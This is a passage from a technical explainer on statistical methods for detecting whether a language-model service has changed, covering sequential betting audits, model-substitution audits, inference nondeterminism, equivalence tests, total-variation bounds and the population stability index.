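| 70B, translation: against Aya-23 35B | 0.0604 | 10 | none detected within 600 samples |

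In the second row, the tolerance is the distance caused by a change in sampling settings. Training on the unrelated tasks still made the model more toxic. Training on a mixture of code description, stereotype detection and sentence rewriting increased toxicity the most, even more than tuning the model to refuse less.

For translation, the tolerance, meaning the difference the tester had agreed to ignore, was the distance between a plain prompt and one with worked examples. With the 8B model, the examples raised the average translation score only from 0.168 to 0.177, while the multilingual model Aya scored 0.297. With the 70B model, they raised it from 0.079 to 0.121, almost matching the larger Aya's 0.123. Any difference between the 70B model and the larger Aya was therefore within the tolerance.

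The paper also compares its strict betting test with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test repeated after every 25 samples, up to 4,000, on unchanged models. The repeated test raised false alarms in two of 24 runs for each of two models and in none for the third. The betting test raised one false alarm in 72 runs. Four false alarms against one is weak evidence that the betting test is better, and testing 160 times per run should normally cause far more than four. The two samples shared their prompts, as they did in the comparison with the rank test, and this probably hid much of the error.

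The test can't detect behavior that the scoring function doesn't measure or that the prompts don't trigger, such as a backdoor. It also needs the baseline model, or stored responses from it, for every prompt. A permanent monitor would need a reset too, because at a tolerance of 0.0038, 4,000 samples from an unchanged model lower the logarithm of wealth by at least 15 on average. If the model changed later, the logarithm of wealth would have to recover from this drop before the test could raise an alarm.

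### Later sequential audits

Several papers from 2026 use betting to reduce the number of queries or human labels needed. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) starts with cheap predictions for all prompts and collects true labels for only some. Each label corrects the predicted average by the prediction's error divided by the prompt's chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. The method then uses betting to test whether the corrected average exceeds a limit.

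Dividing by r keeps the estimate correct on average, but a rarely selected prompt can produce a very large value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), whose method also chooses questions adaptively, shows that the range of valid bets shrinks when some questions are very unlikely to be selected. With a wider range, one such question could make wealth negative.

A tester who watches many services can keep a separate wealth for each. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) does this for streams of data, using an online learning algorithm to adjust the stakes between −½ and ½. The average of several wealths is itself a fair wealth, so the tester can raise one alarm when the average reaches 20. If only one of ten services changes, its wealth has to reach about 200. Going from 20 to 200 takes about 11,500 more outputs if the change is the even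 split and the tester knows the best bet.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit that uses a pilot study on known models to set the number of queries before the tester contacts the suspect service. The tester then requests random numbers or strings, since models differ in how they fail to be random. To detect whether a gateway sends some requests to a cheaper model, IRIS counts responses that would be unusual for the advertised one. When the pilot finds enough of these responses, the number of queries is roughly inversely proportional to the share of diverted requests, as it was for a new token.

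For pairs of models classified as distinguishable in the pilot, IRIS detected a 30% diversion with an average power of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.017. That false-positive rate is low for a single audit, but daily audits would produce about six false alarms a year for each unchanged service.

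## How can a test ignore changes that do not matter?

Given enough outputs, a test of P = Q will raise an alarm on almost any commercial service, because the service's output distribution is never exactly the same from one hour to the next. Some of the variation comes from how the servers compute, even when the model's weights are unchanged. The rest comes from real changes that are too small to affect anyone. A tester can ignore both kinds by deciding in advance how large a change must be to matter, then testing whether the divergence exceeds that limit instead of whether it exceeds zero.

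### Why an unchanged service differs from itself

At temperature zero, a model should always give the same text for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a trial in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with each response 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 responses shared their first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

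The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results every time, which contradicts the common assumption that the order varies because parallel processor cores finish at random times.

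A server processes requests together in groups called batches, and the batch size varies with how many other people are using the service. When the batch size changes, the kernels, which are the routines that carry out each operation on the processor, can add numbers in a different order. When Thinking Machines replaced the kernels with versions that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical. But a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new kernels, so providers have a reason to keep the ordinary ones.

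Noise can come from sources other than batch size. Price and colleagues tested three programs for computing attention, first with a request alone in a fixed batch and then with other requests mixed in. The results from two programs varied only in mixed batches, but those from the third, cuDNN, varied even when the request was alone.

At temperature zero, the output distribution of such a service is therefore a mixture over its server conditions. The same model can produce different mixtures on a quiet night and a busy afternoon.

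### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the distance a tester measures between a service and itself. Chauvin and colleagues measured it for their log-probability test by comparing each original model with itself 1,000 times. To imitate a busy server, they shuffled their 16 test prompts with 48 random prompts from real conversations before each run. They added the extra prompts only for the log-probability test, because at temperatures above zero the random choice of tokens far outweighs the numerical noise.

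An outsider can't control the load on a commercial service but can sample the service's outputs at different hours and on different days. Over two weeks in August 2025, Chauvin and colleagues recorded the log probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the prompt "x", and each token's log probability fluctuated around its average.

Testers usually set a threshold by shuffling outputs between two batches, but this does not account for ordinary drift between the batches. Suppose the share of "Yes" answers averages 50% but drifts from hour to hour with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If a tester compares outputs from two different hours and sets a threshold at the 5% significance level by shuffling them, the threshold does not allow for that drift.

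| Outputs per hour | Threshold from shuffling | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 5.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 38% |

Collecting more outputs each hour makes the problem worse, because the threshold shrinks while the drift stays the same. A threshold of 3.1 points would restore the 5% rate at 10,000 outputs, but the tester can find it only by comparing many hours.

A simple way to set the alarm threshold is to measure the distance from the reference batch to each of 19 later batches, all from a period when the tester trusted the service, and use the largest distance. If nothing has changed, the next batch is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 20 distances, so it will exceed the threshold and cause a false alarm 5% of the time. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires 999 trusted batches. If the provider changed the model during the trusted period,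 the threshold will be too high and the test will miss changes of that size.

Anyone who runs the servers can measure the noise directly, but Price and colleagues found two problems in their experiments. Restarting the software between measurements can produce identical results, which hides the noise. The noise also varies greatly across positions in the text, so a typical value is misleading, and using medians instead of averages underestimated the noise's variance by a factor of about four.

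### A significant change can be tiny

Suppose the share of "Yes" answers was exactly 0.500, and a tester finds 0.502 in a million new outputs. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000,000) = 0.0005, so the difference is four standard errors (a z-score of 4). An unchanged service would produce a gap this large about once in 16,000 batches. The share has almost certainly moved, but only by about 0.2 percentage points. For a fixed change, the z-score grows as the square root of the sample size, so it depends on both the size of the change and the amount of data. A confidence interval separates the two. Here the 90% interval for the new share runs from 50.12% to 50.28%.

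A test that raises no alarm does not prove that nothing changed. With 1,000 outputs, a two-sided test at the 5% level misses a rise from 50% to 52% about three times out of four. If a two-point rise would matter, a result of "no significant change" is very weak evidence that no such rise occurred. The tester should report the test's power to detect the smallest change that matters.

### How to show that nothing important changed

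The null hypothesis of an ordinary test is that nothing has changed. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is instead that the change is at least as large as some margin, and the tester has to reject it before claiming that the service is equivalent to the old one.

Suppose a share used to be 50% and the tester wants to ignore changes smaller than two points. The tester runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to show that the share is below 52% and above 48%. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 48% and 52%. With 1,000 outputs, the interval extends 2.6 points to either side of the observed share, which is too wide to fit in that range, so the test can't succeed whatever share the tester observes.

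With about 8,100 outputs, a service that is still at 50% has a 95% chance of passing the equivalence test. An ordinary two-sided test needs the same number to detect a two-point shift with 95% power. If the true share is 51%, the equivalence test needs about 27,000 outputs because it has to distinguish 51% from 52%. Tests that tolerate small changes generally need more samples, and this is a small example.

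The share of 0.502 from a million outputs fails a test for any change but passes an equivalence test with a margin of one percentage point. Both results are correct, but the equivalence test is more useful to someone deciding whether to keep using the service.

An alarm can also include a tolerance, as in Richter and colleagues' audit, where the null hypothesis is that the change is within the limit. Such a test raises few alarms about tolerable changes, but the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that a change is tolerable. If the confidence interval includes the limit, both this test and an equivalence test are inconclusive. This kind of alarm is useful when a monitor would otherwise interrupt people too often. For a customer deciding whether to accept an update, an equivalence test is more suitable.

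### Total variation as a limit on benchmark scores

Setting a tolerance on a whole distribution requires a measure of distance between distributions. Total variation (TV) has the clearest practical meaning, because the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most TV. If TV is at most 0.01, no benchmark that averages such scores can move by more than one percentage point. An average rating on a scale from 1 to 5 can move by at most 0.04, because that range is four times as wide.

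On a benchmark with many questions, average accuracy can change by at most the average TV across the questions. If five questions out of 100 have a TV of 0.2 and the rest are unchanged, accuracy can move by at most one percentage point. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can compute TV over the answer letters alone, since nothing else in the response affects the score. TV over whole responses would give a much weaker limit. Price and colleagues report a TV of 0.586 between two programs running the same weights, which would allow a score to move by 59 percentage points.

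The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence also limits how much the average score can change, through Pinsker's inequality. However, guaranteeing a change of at most one point this way requires a KL of at most 0.0002, and KL(Q‖P) becomes infinite if Q can produce even one harmless token that P never produces.

To claim that TV is below a limit, the tester needs an upper confidence bound. The plug-in estimate is too high on average, and here that helps. Replacing one of n outputs changes the estimate by at most 1/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality it rarely falls far below its own average. When P is known and the outputs are independent,

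TV(P, Q) ≤ estimated TV + √(log 20 / (2n))

holds with at least 95% confidence, however many tokens there are.

If an unchanged service produces 100 equally likely tokens and a tester samples 10,000 outputs, the estimate averages 0.040 and the added term is 0.012, so the tester can typically claim only that TV is at most 0.052. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about 270,000 outputs, but that guarantee covers every possible score. If only one score matters, an equivalence test with a one-point margin needs at most about 32,500 outputs.

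### When a small distance hides a serious change

Suppose an update makes a model leak another user's data in one response out of 10,000, which it never did before. On a service that answers a million requests a day, that is 100 leaks a day. The total variation distance rises by only 0.0001, so a test with a limit of 0.01 would allow a hundred times as many leaks.

An overall distance can't detect a leak that appears in 1 of 10,000 outputs at practical sample sizes. With 100 equally likely tokens and 30,000 outputs, the estimated TV averages 0.023 even when the service hasn't changed, which is more than 200 times the change the leak causes. Testing for the leak directly is far more sensitive. As with any new token this rare, 29,956 outputs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

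If the old model already leaked once in 100,000 outputs, a single leak is no longer proof of a change. Raising the alarm at three or more leaks in 63,000 outputs keeps both error rates below 5%.

Choosing the prompts well can reduce the number of outputs the test needs. If all the leaks come from 1% of the requests, and the tester knows which kind, sampling only those raises the leak rate to one in 100, and the test then needs 299 outputs. The tester also has to recognize a leak. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs would flag about 30 of them in a sample of 30,000, along with the three real leaks expected, so a person would have to read the flagged responses.

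A chi-square limit restricts increases in rare events more tightly than a TV limit does. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a score can change by at most √(χ²(Q‖P) × V), where V is the variance of the score under P. For an event with probability p, V is p(1 − p), which is small when the event is rare. If p starts at one in 10,000, a TV limit of 0.01 allows it to rise to about one in 99, while a chi-square limit of 0.01 allows it to rise to about one in 900. That is still an elevenfold increase. Chi-square is also infinite if an event that never happened before starts to happen. If the tester can name a harm in advance, it is better to test for it directly than to limit any overall distance.

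### The population stability index

Companies that monitor other kinds of models often use the population stability index (PSI). A bank, for instance, divides credit scores into bins and compares each bin's share of current applicants with its share when the bank built its model. With P and Q as the old and new shares,

PSI = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) log(Q(x)/P(x)) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P).

It is the symmetrized KL divergence. For the refund chatbot, PSI is 0.0093 + 0.0132, or about 0.023.

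Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the population stability index and its customary limits to a 1994 work by Lewis. A value below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that a bank has to rebuild its model. Current software uses similar limits. For example, Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* puts a moderate difference at 0.1 and a severe one at 0.2. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these limits without reference to Type I or Type II error rates.

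For small changes, each KL divergence is about χ²/2, so PSI is about χ². If nothing has changed, two batches of n and m outputs in B bins then give an average PSI of about

(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

If the service has not changed, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The table uses this approximation with ten bins.

| Outputs per batch | Average PSI | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Chance of PSI above 0.10 |
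|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | almost zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | almost zero |

With 200 outputs per batch, more than a third of checks on an unchanged service would therefore call for an investigation.

A fixed PSI limit works as a tolerance when samples are large, because the estimated PSI is then close to its true value. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a limit of 0.25 with a known reference and ten equal bins. When the population had not changed, the estimated PSI reached the limit 24% of the time with 50 observations. When the true PSI was 0.1, it reached the limit 55% of the time with 50 observations and 0.03% of the time with 500. They count the low rate at 500 as a failure to detect a moderate shift, but a limit of 0.25 is supposed to exclude shifts that small.

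The customary PSI limits are poor tolerances, however, because nobody derived them from the harm a change would do. If the share of correct answers falls from 57.5% to 42.5%, PSI is only 0.09, which is too low to prompt action under those limits. A tenfold rise in a harmful output, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, adds only 0.0002 to PSI.

Empty bins can also make PSI miss a large change. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues give for PSI leaves out any bin with no current observations, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose one of ten equal bins shrinks from 10% to 0.1% and the others grow in proportion. PSI is then 0.47, far above both limits. If the bin empties completely, PSI is only 0.011.

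Potgieter and colleagues propose replacing PSI with the chi-square divergence and having the user choose δ, the largest acceptable change in any bin's share. The alarm threshold comes from the worst case within that tolerance, so it adapts to the sample size and the number of bins. For ten equal bins and δ = 0.01, the worst case moves five bins up by one percentage point and five down by one, which gives a χ² of 0.01 and a TV of 0.05. With 10,000 observations, the alarm threshold is about 0.0145. If every bin moves by 1.5 points instead, the test almost always detects the change.

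This method can miss changes that exceed its tolerance because it defines the tolerance by the largest change in a single bin but measures the total change across all bins. If one bin gains two percentage points and another loses two, both exceed the one-point tolerance, but χ² is only 0.008 and the test raises an alarm less than 1% of the time. Testing each bin separately against that tolerance, with the 5% false-alarm allowance divided among the ten tests, would detect this change about 95% of the time.
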